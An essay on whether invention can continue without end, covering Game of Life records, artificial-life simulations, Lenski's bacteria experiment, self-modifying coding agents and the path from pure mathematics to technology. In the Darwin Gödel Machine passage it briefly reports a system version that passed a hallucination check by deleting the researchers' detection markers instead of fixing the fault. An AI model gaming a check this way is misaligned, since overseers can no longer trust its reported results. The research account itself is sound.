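Gliders on the same path interfere with each other if they are fewer than 14 generations apart, so no gun can have a period shorter than 14. Wolfram's *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century*, a study of Life's history published in March 2025, contrasts Gosper's gun with a gun of period 15 that appeared 54 years later, in 2024. LifeWiki's *Gun* lists others between them, of period 24 in 1997, 22 in 2000 and 20 in 2013. The guns of periods 16 and 15 appeared less than five hours apart, according to Johnston's *First true period 15 and 16 glider guns found*. On 16 March 2025, two days before Wolfram published his study,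 Matthias Merzenich and James Pascua found a gun of period 14, the shortest possible.

These last guns added less practical power than their dates suggest, because since 1995 enthusiasts had been able to produce a glider every 14 generations by interweaving the streams of several slower guns. In the newer guns, the whole mechanism repeats each time it fires. In December 2023, enthusiasts had no gun of this kind for 15 possible periods. By July 2026 they had built guns for eight of these, leaving 17, 19, 23, 26, 29, 31 and 38.

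The same limit applies to reflectors. The first one anybody built from still lifes needed 4,840 generations to recover. Improvements reduced this to 850, then 444, and the Snark reduced it to 43. Later reflectors can save at most another 29 generations. But the step from 444 to 43 also made oscillators of periods 43 and 53 possible, so a late improvement on one goal completed part of another.

In Life, long gaps between discoveries have been poor evidence that little was left to find. Enthusiasts found four spaceships in 1970 and a couple of variants soon afterwards, then no more until 1989. They found no new guns between 1971 and 1990. According to Wolfram, many felt by the end of the 1970s that they had made the easy discoveries. Then someone invented a systematic way to search for spaceships, computers got faster and the web brought enthusiasts together. LifeWiki lists spaceships with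 new speeds found as recently as June 2026.

### Shrinking a spaceship

On 4 September 2014 Dave Greene completed the first spaceship that moves 31 cells every 240 generations. LifeWiki's *Shield bug* gives its size as 934,852 by 290,482 cells, about 3.6 million of them alive. It moves along trails of blocks that it must build ahead of itself and clear away behind. Later the same day Chris Cain finished a version with a more compact front end and mostly the same parts. LifeWiki's *Centipede* gives its size as 11,652 by 126,714 cells, 1/184 of the area of Greene's ship.

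Wolfram shows a version from early 2025 that measures 11,974 by 45,755 cells. He says its area is 1,300 times smaller than the original's, but the dimensions he prints give a factor of about 500. The live cell count also fell, from 621,000 in Cain's version to about 76,000 in December 2024 and 24,460 in June 2025, according to LifeWiki's *31c/240 orthogonal*.

Whether progress slowed down depends on the measure. Cain's redesign on the first day achieved most of the reduction in area, but it cut the number of live cells by a factor of six, and later designs cut it by a further factor of 25. By either measure the shrinking must end, because a pattern can't have fewer than one live cell. Wolfram has no doubt that a much smaller spaceship with this speed exists, but nobody knows how small it is or how to search for it efficiently.

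In December 2025 a newcomer to the forum thread *31c/240 caterpillar working notes* asked why nobody had made the spaceship any smaller since June. Greene replied that few people are experts on any one topic, and that when they run out of ideas, progress stops until someone else learns enough to have new ones. Others had meanwhile worked on a gun to fire these spaceships. *P131072 leaf bug gun*, by Entity Valkyrie 2, describes the first one, which dates from August 2025 and has more than 16 million live cells.

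### Old parts and new searches

Wolfram wanted to know how much new patterns build on older ones. He took the patterns that enthusiasts had thought worth naming and recording, and split each into groups of live cells too far apart to affect each other in the next generation. Then he checked when each group had first appeared.

Searches have found many new parts since the first years of Life, but builders have mostly kept using the early ones. The most common is the eater, a small still life noticed in 1971 that can absorb a glider or other debris and then recover its shape. Oscillators are a partial exception, because a builder can immediately use a newly found oscillator to make others whose periods are multiples of its own.

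These counts probably understate later progress. When a builder copies an entire modern device, Wolfram counts only the elementary pieces in it. He compares this to listing a computer's transistors while ignoring the design of its processor. Still, the finding suggests that builders can keep making new designs for decades from a small set of old parts.

Wolfram also checked the written descriptions of recent patterns for signs of how they were made, and concluded that search, in which a computer tries huge numbers of patterns, has overtaken deliberate construction. Catagolue, the largest search project, had tested more than 450 trillion random starting patterns by late 2023. Patterns found by search tend to be smaller than constructed ones, and harder to understand because they don't divide into separate parts.

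Construction still beats random search for some goals. One is making a pattern that lasts as long as possible before dying out completely. Among nearly 10^16 random 16-by-16 patterns, the longest-lived survived for 1,413 generations. In 2022 enthusiasts constructed a 32-by-32 pattern that lasts 30,274 generations. A 116-by-86 pattern from 2023 lasts more than 17↑↑↑3 generations, a tower of 17s whose height is the value of a tower of 17 seventeens. The patterns differ in size, so the comparison isn't fair, but no practical random search would find anything like the last one.

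### Machines that compute and build

Enthusiasts argued early on that Life could contain universal computers and universal constructors. Ghassaei (2020) dates Conway's proof that self-replicating patterns exist to 1982. The proof didn't supply a runnable pattern, and working Turing machines weren't built until around 2000. Adam Goucher combined a universal computer with a constructor in 2009, according to b3s23life's *New Wrinkles in the Slow-Salvo Construction Game* (2014).

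In May 2010 Andrew Wade completed Gemini, a spaceship that moves by building a copy of itself farther along its path. *Gemini Expedition* (2021) gives its size as more than 800,000 cells. Gemini takes 33,699,586 generations to move 5,120 cells in one direction and 1,024 in the other. In November 2018, cp4space's *Fully self-directed replication* (2018) announced a pattern that builds four copies of itself one after another and then self-destructs to make room for them.

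The latest machine of this kind starts as a single line of cells. According to LifeWiki's *Unidimensional spaceship*, the line burns away and produces spaceships, which build a device that reads the rest of the line as a tape of instructions. The device then builds a universal constructor, which rebuilds the line elsewhere. Enthusiasts set this goal in 2016, and a user called Hippo.69 achieved it in December 2025. LifeWiki's *Unidimensional spaceship 2* lists a shorter version from 2026 that is 795,435,669 cells long.

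Builders have also worked through much of the list of possible spaceship speeds. No spaceship can travel through empty space faster than one cell every two generations along a row or column, or one cell every four along a diagonal. Builders had achieved every diagonal speed below the limit by September 2020, and every speed below the limit along rows and columns by April 2022. In other directions, there are many speeds that no one has yet built.

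### Fixed laws and new goals

By 2010, people had found or built Life patterns that keep time, move, carry signals, compute and copy themselves. Nearly everything since then has been a new period, speed or size, or a new combination of these abilities. In Bostrom's terms, the basic capabilities arrived early and later inventions are variations on them. An enthusiast could object that a spaceship that starts as a single line of cells is more than a variation. There is no agreed way to settle this, since the rules of Life include no ranking of patterns by importance.

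Wolfram concludes that irreducibility guarantees an endless supply of inventions in Life, and that "the only thing that might end" is the set of objectives. He counts the search for oscillators as solved unless people insist on the smallest ones. So far enthusiasts have always found another objective, often by adding a condition to a goal they had already met.

Life's lists are endless partly because its space is unlimited. A track of Snarks with period one million needs sides about half a million diagonals long, and longer periods need longer tracks. A box of fixed size can hold only finitely many patterns, so it allows only finitely many periods.

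Building in Life is also free, so an engineer can put down 3.6 million live cells as easily as three. A pattern that works once always works, because nothing in Life wears out. Real manufacturers would never have built anything as wasteful as Greene's first spaceship, and the cost of materials and testing would probably have stopped many of the later projects. But Life has very few engineers. Greene's reply suggests that some of the pauses in progress reflect a shortage of people with ideas, which a profitable industry could relieve by hiring more.

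The stakes are also small. cp4space's *Recent discoveries in Conway's Life* reports that the Snark won two $100 prizes, one of which had gone unclaimed for twelve years. Wars and new diseases force people to improve real technology, but no such pressure forces anyone to make a better glider gun. Real technology therefore probably acquires new goals faster than Life does, and some of them matter a great deal. People wanted an oscillator of period 19 because it was missing from a list, and they can always draw up another list. Their ability to keep doing so tells us little about how often a civilization will need a capability it doesn't already have.

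## Whether evolving systems produce novelty without end

In the Game of Life, people supplied every new goal. But biological evolution has produced photosynthesis, eyes, flight and human brains over more than 3.5 billion years without engineers or foresight, and it shows no sign of stopping. Perhaps continued invention needs only variation, selection and time. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in computers, have tried to reproduce this open-endedness, mostly without success.

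### Simulations that level off

The ecologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, the first famous attempt to make a system that keeps evolving new things. Programs in Tierra share a computer's memory and copy themselves with occasional errors, and the system deletes some of them when the memory fills up. Ray started with one program of 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved. They were too short to copy themselves, so they used their neighbours' copying code. Some hosts then became resistant, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. But these novelties appeared early, and long runs mostly rearranged what had already evolved.

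In Avida, a system by Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown, programs earn extra running time by doing logical operations on the numbers they read. In a 2003 experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, the hardest operation, testing whether two bits are equal, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Avida has a limit because there are only 16 functions of two bits. Nine remain if we drop those that ignore both inputs or copy one, and count functions that differ only in the order of their inputs as one. The experiment rewarded those nine. A population that has mastered them can still become faster, but it has no new operation to evolve.

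### What counts as open-ended

Whether a system has levelled off depends on what we count. In 1992 Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a statistic that gives each component of a population, such as a gene or a family of species, a counter that rises while the component survives. To find out how long useless components last, researchers run a "shadow" copy of the system in which components survive by chance. Components that outlast anything in the shadow are probably useful. In 1998 Bedau and colleagues classed evolution as unbounded if such components keep arriving while their number or their average counter value keeps growing. The fossil record of the past 540 million years passed this test, but Echo, a simulated ecology by John Holland, failed it. Alastair Channon later reported that his own simulation, Geb, had passed.

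Few people concluded from Geb's result that the problem was solved. The statistic measures how long components last, so a system could pass by producing one useful variant after another of the same thing. In 2016, Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues distinguished between variation, which an existing model of the system already covers, and innovation, which requires scientists to change the model. A simulated animal with a gene for leg length can evolve new lengths forever without evolving a wing. This distinction resembles the one between a new aircraft and a "basic" capability such as flight in Bostrom's conjecture, and it is vague in the same way. If the model of life is the set of all possible DNA sequences, every organism that ever lived counts as a variation.

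Researchers at Google DeepMind made the observer part of the definition. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended for an observer who watches it produce a series of artefacts and tries to predict the next ones, if two conditions hold:

- The artefacts are novel. If the observer stops learning at any point, there is always some later artefact that is harder to predict than the ones before it.
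- The artefacts are learnable. For any particular artefact, an observer who has seen more of the earlier ones predicts it better.

A television showing random static fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned that every dot is random, later images are no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to an alien who knows all of aeronautics.

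This definition excludes much worthless novelty, but it doesn't require the surprises to stay large. Suppose an observer who has seen *t* artefacts predicts artefact number *T* with an error of 1 − *t*/*T*. The error grows with *T* and shrinks with *t*, so the system meets the definition, yet the error never exceeds 1. The definition also leaves the observer to judge usefulness by choosing which features are worth predicting.

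Hughes and colleagues accept that a system may be open-ended for only a limited time. Their example is AdA, an AI agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. Its abilities kept surprising people for about a month of training and then began to level off, because the tasks were not varied enough and the agent's neural network was too small.

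### Repetition in a finite world

A simulation on a real computer has a finite number of states and must eventually repeat itself, so a sceptic could say that none is open-ended. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) built their definition of open-ended evolution around this objection in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*. A row of *w* black or white cells that follows a fixed rule in isolation must repeat within 2^w steps. They call a row's evolution unbounded if contact with an environment keeps it from repeating for longer than that. They also require innovation, meaning that no isolated row of the same width could produce the same sequence of states under any of the 256 elementary rules.

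The experiments used rows of three to seven cells whose rule changed over time. When the rule changed at random, the share of runs that met both requirements fell from 7.4 percent at three cells to 0.0005 percent at seven. When the rule depended only on the environment, the share fell from 42 percent to 0.7 percent. The share fell by the smallest proportion when the rule depended on both the row's own state and the environment. With an environment two and a half times as wide as the row, 28 percent of runs with three cells met both requirements, as did 5 percent of those with seven. Living cells work somewhat like this, since their genes make proteins that switch other genes on and off.

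These rows stay novel only because their surroundings influence them, and only briefly. An isolated row of seven cells must repeat within 128 steps, so a run needs to go only slightly longer without repeating to count as novel. The row, its rule and its environment together have fewer than ten billion possible states, so the whole system must eventually repeat too.

Larger systems take so long to repeat that repetition hardly matters. If a rule moves between states as if at random, the number of steps before the first repeat is typically about the square root of the number of states. At a billion steps a second, a row of 180 cells would then run for more than three times the age of the universe before repeating. The sceptic is right that a finite system cannot produce new states forever, but nobody will ever see an ordinary simulation run out of them.

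A system can also easily run for a long time without repeating a state. A 100-bit counter that adds 1 at every step won't repeat within the age of the universe, and it never does anything interesting. Tierra and AdA stopped producing novelty when they had visited almost none of their possible states.

### The link with undecidability

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, proved a theorem about systems that never repeat. They consider a deterministic population that follows a computable rule from a known starting state and has no limit on its number of possible states. The population is adapted at a given moment if some program of at most a fixed length can turn its state into a description of the environment. The idea is that an organism suited to its surroundings carries information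 about them. The environment may change, and the population must be adapted at infinitely many moments.

They also needed a measure of complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is unsuitable, because by that measure a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on produces ever more complex things. One of the measures they chose is sophistication. It splits the shortest description of a string into a program that captures the pattern and data that fill in the accidental details, and it counts only the program. A million coin tosses have almost no sophistication, since the program only has to print the data. Another measure they chose is a version of Bennett's logical depth that uses busy beaver numbers. A system has *strong* open-endedness if its complexity keeps reaching new highs and never falls back far.

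The theorem is that in a strongly open-ended system, no program can list infinitely many of the moments at which the population is adapted. To see roughly why, suppose a program could. One could then describe the population at the *i*-th moment it lists with that program, the rule and the number *i*. Most large numbers have no pattern, so *i* counts as accidental detail, and all the structure is in a program whose length doesn't depend on *i*. The population's complexity would therefore keep falling back to about the same low level, which can't happen in a strongly open-ended system.

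Undecidability is thus necessary for strong open-endedness, but it isn't sufficient. The universal computer whose pauses keep doubling is undecidable in the long run but very dull to watch. The theorem also doesn't show that any real system is strongly open-ended, and it may show that none is. If a program can compute both the population and its environment, it can list every adapted moment by running all the short programs on every state in parallel and recording each success. Complexity therefore can't keep growing across all the adapted moments of such a system. At most it can grow along some selection of them that no program could pick out. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues do give an example of strong open-endedness, adapted from a model by Chaitin in which programs evolve towards larger and larger busy beaver numbers, but no computer could run their example.

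The choice of measure explains much of this. Sophistication ignores how long a pattern takes to compute, so anything that a short rule eventually produces counts as simple at most times. If short physical laws computed the history of life from a simple beginning, whales and forests would nearly always score low, so sophistication is a poor measure of what people mean by invention. The theorem doesn't cover Bennett's original version of logical depth, which does count computing time. The three researchers conjecture that similar limits hold for every adequate measure, but acknowledge that Bennett's method for producing deep strings challenges this conjecture.

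### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest measured case of continuing evolution is a laboratory experiment that Richard Lenski began in the late 1980s with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day a researcher moves one hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, until the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can later thaw to compete against their descendants. They measure fitness as the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates.

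The environment stays the same, so this is close to a fixed goal. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist twenty years earlier might have expected the bacteria to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves with the fitness data from 50,000 generations. Both curves rise more and more slowly, but only the first has a ceiling:

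- *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431), which never exceeds 1.7007;
- *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095, a power law, which has no upper limit.

Here *w* is average fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations. The power law fitted much better. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted later fitness accurately, while the curve with a ceiling predicted too little improvement.

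In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested both curves on new data from more than 1,100 competitions, using samples from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1 percent on average. The power law had predicted 3.9 percent and the curve with a ceiling 1.3 percent.

This is good evidence against a ceiling near 1.7, but it can't rule out a higher one. If the power law holds, fitness will reach 2 after about 286,000 generations and 3 after about 20 million. At the laboratory's pace, 20 million generations would take more than 8,000 years, and a ceiling at 3 couldn't be detected before then. Reaching 10 would take about 2.7 billion years. A process can therefore grow without limit and still add very little on any human timescale.

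Later work has qualified the result without overturning it. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that it is hard to tell from a slowing curve alone why the gains shrink, since quite different genetic models produce similar curves. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, re-analysed the competitions with fitness measured per day instead of per generation. The long-term trend was the same, but a different population ranked as the fittest. *The stagnation paradox* adds that the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone. They have become better at taking up glucose before their ancestors can, so their improvement is partly relative to a competitor and not simply progress on a fixed goal.

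The 2015 data exclude the most inventive of the twelve populations, which began to feed on citrate after about 31,000 generations. Citrate is a chemical in the liquid that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Zachary Blount and colleagues traced the change to an extra copy of an existing gene, next to a genetic switch that stays on when oxygen is present. This was a new kind of ability, not another small gain in speed, and it made the standard fitness test unusable for that population. None of the other eleven had evolved it. The experiment continues, and the LTEE's *Return of the coli* records that it restarted at Michigan State University in September 2025 at 82,000 generations, after a period in Texas.

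### Programs that judge and rewrite programs

Natural selection determines which bacteria spread, but artificial-life researchers usually have to decide for themselves which simulations are interesting. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) instead uses an AI model trained on a very large collection of images and captions. The model converts each picture of a simulation into a list of numbers, and a program searches for simulations whose later pictures keep producing lists far from the earlier ones. The search found unfamiliar flocking patterns and some rules in the same family as the Game of Life that appeared to be open-ended. That family has only 2^18 = 262,144 rules, because each rule specifies only whether a live cell and a dead cell will be alive at the next step for each number of live neighbours from 0 to 8.

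The judge is limited as well, because it converts every picture into a list of fixed length with values in a fixed range. Only finitely many pictures can be at least a given distance apart in that range. The number may be huge, but past some point every new picture must resemble an old one by the judge's measure. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) added a second model that watches the simulation and proposes what it should turn into next. Machines can now supply goals as well as meet them, though the goals come from a model trained on what people have already pictured and described. Nobody has claimed that the patterns from either project are useful outside research.

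Programs that write software have produced more practical results. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved the change was an improvement. Nobody could build a practical one, because such proofs are too hard to find. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, replaced proof with testing. Its system uses a language model to write software, including new versions of its own code. It keeps an archive of past versions, including some that aren't the current best, because a mediocre version may lead to a good one.

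After 80 rounds of modifying its own code, the Darwin Gödel Machine could fix 50 percent of the real software bugs in a standard test, up from 20 percent. On a second test, of programming exercises in several languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. These gains are useful, but neither score can pass 100 percent. The underlying language model didn't change, and neither did the procedure that managed the archive and chose which versions to modify. In a side experiment meant to stop the system from inventing results of tests it hadn't run, one version scored well without fixing the problem, by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect it.

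Work published in 2026 loosens some of these restrictions. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, chooses which version to modify by how well that version's descendants perform. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has the versions share experience. A system called Hyperagents can change its own procedure for making changes, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with improvements in several fields and calls it "fully open-ended". The phrase is accurate if it means the system can alter the way it improves itself. That ability doesn't show that the improvements will continue, and these systems are far too new to have a record like that of the bacteria. Like AlphaEvolve, they also still need some test of whether a change is an improvement, and progress on any one test must level off.

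A system that wrote its own tests could escape that limit, but people might lose the ability to judge its output. Hughes and colleagues point out that a machine with a better memory than ours could keep finding its own output new and learnable after humans could no longer follow it. By their definition, the system would then no longer be open-ended for us. Its output might still give us new capabilities, since a drug can cure a patient even if no doctor understands why.

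## How often pure mathematics becomes technology

Historians of mathematics describe many theorems that found a use only decades or centuries after people understood them. In the best-known cases, something other than mathematics delayed the technology. These stories are therefore weak evidence that any theorem, however abstract, might one day become a tool, or that an endless supply of theorems could lead to endless invention.

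### Four famous cases

Around 200 BC Apollonius wrote the standard Greek treatise on conic sections, the curves formed when a plane cuts a cone. In 1609 Johannes Kepler announced that Mars moves round the Sun in one of these curves, an ellipse. Kepler could discover this because he had Tycho Brahe's observations, which were accurate to about a thirtieth of a degree. He gave up his best circular orbit because it was wrong by four times that amount.

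Kepler then tried an egg-shaped orbit and approximated it with an ellipse, because the Greeks had already worked out the ellipse's properties. This saved him work, but he could probably have managed without it. An ellipse is a circle shrunk evenly in one direction, and for Mars the shrinkage is less than half a percent. His discovery that Mars's orbit is an ellipse was also science and not yet technology, since engineers first needed it for spaceflight, almost 350 years later.

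The number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that nobody had found a warlike use for his subject and that nobody was likely to for many years. In the 1970s number theory became the basis of public-key codes, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the key's owner can unlock it. Suppose the owner multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes 33 together with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to a secret exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. The method relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763. The secret exponent is easy to find for someone who knows the two primes, but very hard for anyone else when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

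For two centuries nobody wanted such a code, because nobody had computers to run it or networks to use it on. James Ellis, of the British signals agency GCHQ, had the idea in 1970 but no practical method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a new colleague who had studied number theory, heard about the problem and, as he later recalled, solved it in about half an hour. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the version above independently in 1977. Euler's theorem has a short proof, so cryptographers could probably have worked it out when they needed it, though that would have taken longer. But the elliptic-curve codes that Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed in 1985 draw on a century of difficult theory, and it is hard to imagine anyone developing all of it just to get shorter keys.

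People worked out the theory behind medical scanning when they needed it. An X-ray beam measures the total density along a line through the body, and a scanner has to recover the density at each point from many such totals. Suppose a square is divided into four cells. If the top row adds up to 5, the left column to 3, and the diagonal through the other two corners to 6, the top left cell must be (5 + 3 − 6)/2 = 1. Johann Radon had already solved the general problem, for every line through a continuous object, in 1917.

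The physicist Allan Cormack needed Radon's result in the 1950s, couldn't find it in the literature, and worked it out himself. He learned of Radon's paper about fourteen years later. Ronald Bracewell had meanwhile solved the same problem to map radio waves from the Sun. Godfrey Hounsfield, who built the scanner that first examined a patient in 1971, didn't use Radon's formula. His computer estimated a value for each cell in a grid and corrected the estimates repeatedly. The scanner couldn't be built until computers and good detectors were available, and it would probably have arrived at the same time if Radon had never written his paper.

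Finite fields are systems of finitely many elements that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided without leaving the system. Évariste Galois described them in 1830, and in 1960 Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon used them to protect data from errors. To send the numbers 3 and 5, we can take the line y = 3 + 5x and send its heights at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 3, 8, 13 and 18. If the 13 arrives as a 20, the other three points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four, so the receiver can recover the 3 and the 5. In ordinary arithmetic the heights would keep growing, but in a field of 256 elements every result fits in eight bits. Compact disc players used codes of this kind from 1982.

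Engineers had no such use for Galois's work before digital communication and Claude Shannon's theory of it. Without that work, they could have used remainders after division by the prime 257, which would have taken slightly more space. They could also have used a design that Robert Gallager invented in the early 1960s, which needs very little algebra. The codes that come closest to Shannon's limit descend from it.

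| Mathematics | Use | Delay | Missing link | Theory needed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conic sections, about 200 BC | Kepler's orbits, 1609 | about 1,800 years | Precise observations | Probably not |
| Euler's theorem, 1763 | Public-key codes, 1973 | 210 years | Computers and the idea of a public key | Probably not, but it saved time |
| Radon transform, 1917 | CT scanner, 1971 | 54 years | Computers and detectors | No |
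| Finite fields, 1830 | Reed–Solomon codes, 1960 | 130 years | Digital communication | Probably not, but it saved time |

More theorems would not have shortened any of these four delays. Engineers sometimes had to wait for mathematics, but not for long. A method for Ellis's idea came three years later, and Elwyn Berlekamp found a fast decoding procedure for Reed and Solomon's codes in 1968, eight years after they introduced them.

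### Correcting for selection

These four cases are famous because they worked. So are the seven in *The unplanned impact of mathematics* (Rowlett, 2011, *Nature*), which Rowlett collected by asking historians of mathematics for stories of unplanned impact. The collection leaves out theorems that found no use, so it can't show how often theorems become useful. Rowlett makes the more modest argument that nobody can tell in advance which mathematics will matter, so societies should let mathematicians follow their curiosity.

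The best of the seven examples is topology, the study of shapes without regard to distance. It began with a puzzle about the bridges of Königsberg in 1735 and had almost no uses until the 1990s. Biologists now use it to study knotted DNA, and phone companies use it to find gaps in their coverage. But three of the seven began with a practical or physical problem. Probability theory grew out of gambling, and Fourier's series became important through the study of heat. Parrondo's paradox, in which alternating between two losing games can produce a winning one, came from a device physicists had proposed.

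Another of the stories is about the Kepler conjecture, that greengrocers stack oranges in the densest possible way. When Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, a greengrocer on television called the work a waste of taxpayers' money. According to the collection, though, sphere packing is at the heart of modern communication. In the 1970s Gordon Lang built a modem whose signals he arranged like the centres of tightly packed spheres in eight dimensions. But Lang needed only a good arrangement, and a computer can check how good a particular arrangement is. He didn't need Hales's theorem, or even a proof that his own eight-dimensional arrangement was the densest, which Maryna Viazovska found only in 2016.

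We can roughly gauge the odds from the number of theorems. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam estimated in 1976 that people publish about 200,000 a year. At that rate, they have published ten million in the half-century since. If historians could name a thousand of these with a striking unplanned use, far more than any collection contains, the share would be one in 10,000. The true share could be higher, since many uses go unrecorded and recent theorems have had little time to be applied.

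Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the connection more systematically in *The Dual Frontier*, published in *Science* in 2017. They traced citations among 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. An article that a patent cites directly is at distance 1. An article is at distance 2 if no patent cites it but a distance-1 article does, and so on. They found that 80 percent of the articles with at least one citation connect to a later patent, and 61 percent of patents connect back to an article. The typical distance was two to four steps. Mathematics ranked farthest from patents, while fields such as nanotechnology were close to them.

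Citations can connect a theorem to a patent even if the theorem contributed nothing to the invention. If ten later articles cite each article, up to 100,000 articles are five citations away from a theorem, and one patent citing any of them is enough to make the connection. The measure can also miss real contributions, because inventors use Euler's theorem without citing Euler, and patent citations serve mainly to establish what is legally new.

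Poege and colleagues (2019), in *Science quality and the value of inventions*, found that patents are far more likely to cite articles that are highly cited by other scientists, and that patents building on such articles are worth more. Krieger and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on the shoulders of science*, used Ahmadpoor and Jones's measure to compare the private value of patents at different distances from science. Both studies cover the sciences in general, so they can't show how often a theorem in pure mathematics finds a use. They do suggest that a minority of results accounts for most of the usefulness, in which case the number of theorems is a poor guide to the number of uses.

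### Why mathematics applies at all

The usefulness of mathematics in physics puzzled the physicist Eugene Wigner. In a 1960 essay, he noted that Newton could check his law of gravity only to about 4 percent, yet it later proved accurate to better than one part in a million. In the 1920s, physicists used matrix algebra to describe hydrogen, and the same rules later gave the lowest energy of helium correctly to one part in ten million. Wigner saw no reason why concepts that mathematicians had chosen for their beauty should describe nature so accurately beyond the data that the theories were first based on.

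One reply is that mathematicians got many of those concepts from nature. The historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness argued in 2008 that much mathematics grew up alongside physics, so it is unsurprising that the two fit well. For example, Rowlett's contributors explain that Hilbert space, the abstract setting of quantum mechanics, came from a century of work on difficulties in the series Fourier had used to describe heat. Bernhard Riemann's curved spaces of 1854 later became the language of general relativity, but Riemann had foreseen that they might describe the physical world.

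The mathematician Richard Hamming gave another reply in 1980. He argued that people choose the mathematics that fits a situation and discard the rest, and that much of human experience has never fitted any mathematics well. Neither reply fully explains the accuracy of Newton's law of gravitation or of the helium calculations, because choosing a tool to match known data doesn't make it match data nobody has collected yet. That part of Wigner's puzzle seems to be about the simplicity of physical laws, and it gives little reason to expect that most mathematics will be useful.

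Codes are less mysterious because engineers choose an arithmetic, such as that of a finite field, rather than finding it in nature, and then build equipment that obeys it. In principle, they could turn almost any computable structure into a device this way, but people benefit only if the device does something they want better than the alternatives.

The dispute matters for theorems that people don't choose themselves. If mathematics is useful largely because people developed it to solve their own problems, theorems that answer questions nobody had a reason to ask should be useful less often.

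### Machine-produced mathematics

Since 2025, after an unpromising start, machines have been producing research mathematics, and the supply of theorems has begun to grow much faster. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the list's website, objected that the model had only found published solutions he had missed.

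FrontierMath is a collection of hard problems with definite answers, maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best score on Tier 4, its hardest tier, was about 5 percent. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of the problems and then solved the last one that had defeated every AI system, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Like checkers, the tier was a fixed goal that could be saturated. Its problems had known answers, so solving them added no new theorems.

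On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results it thought significant into 372 families. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important conjecture about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. OpenAI estimated that a result took, on average, about three hours of thinking time on ChatGPT Pro.

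About 42 percent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the rest to be right or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had generated some of the questions itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, some of these theorems are the kind that should find uses less often.

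The most famous results have held up so far, but the checking has been uneven. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations engineers use for moving fluids. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then found that the Lean proof and the accompanying paper don't match, though Hansen thinks the Lean proof is probably a correct solution. In November a committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. They had checked that the Lean version states the right theorem, but said they didn't fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

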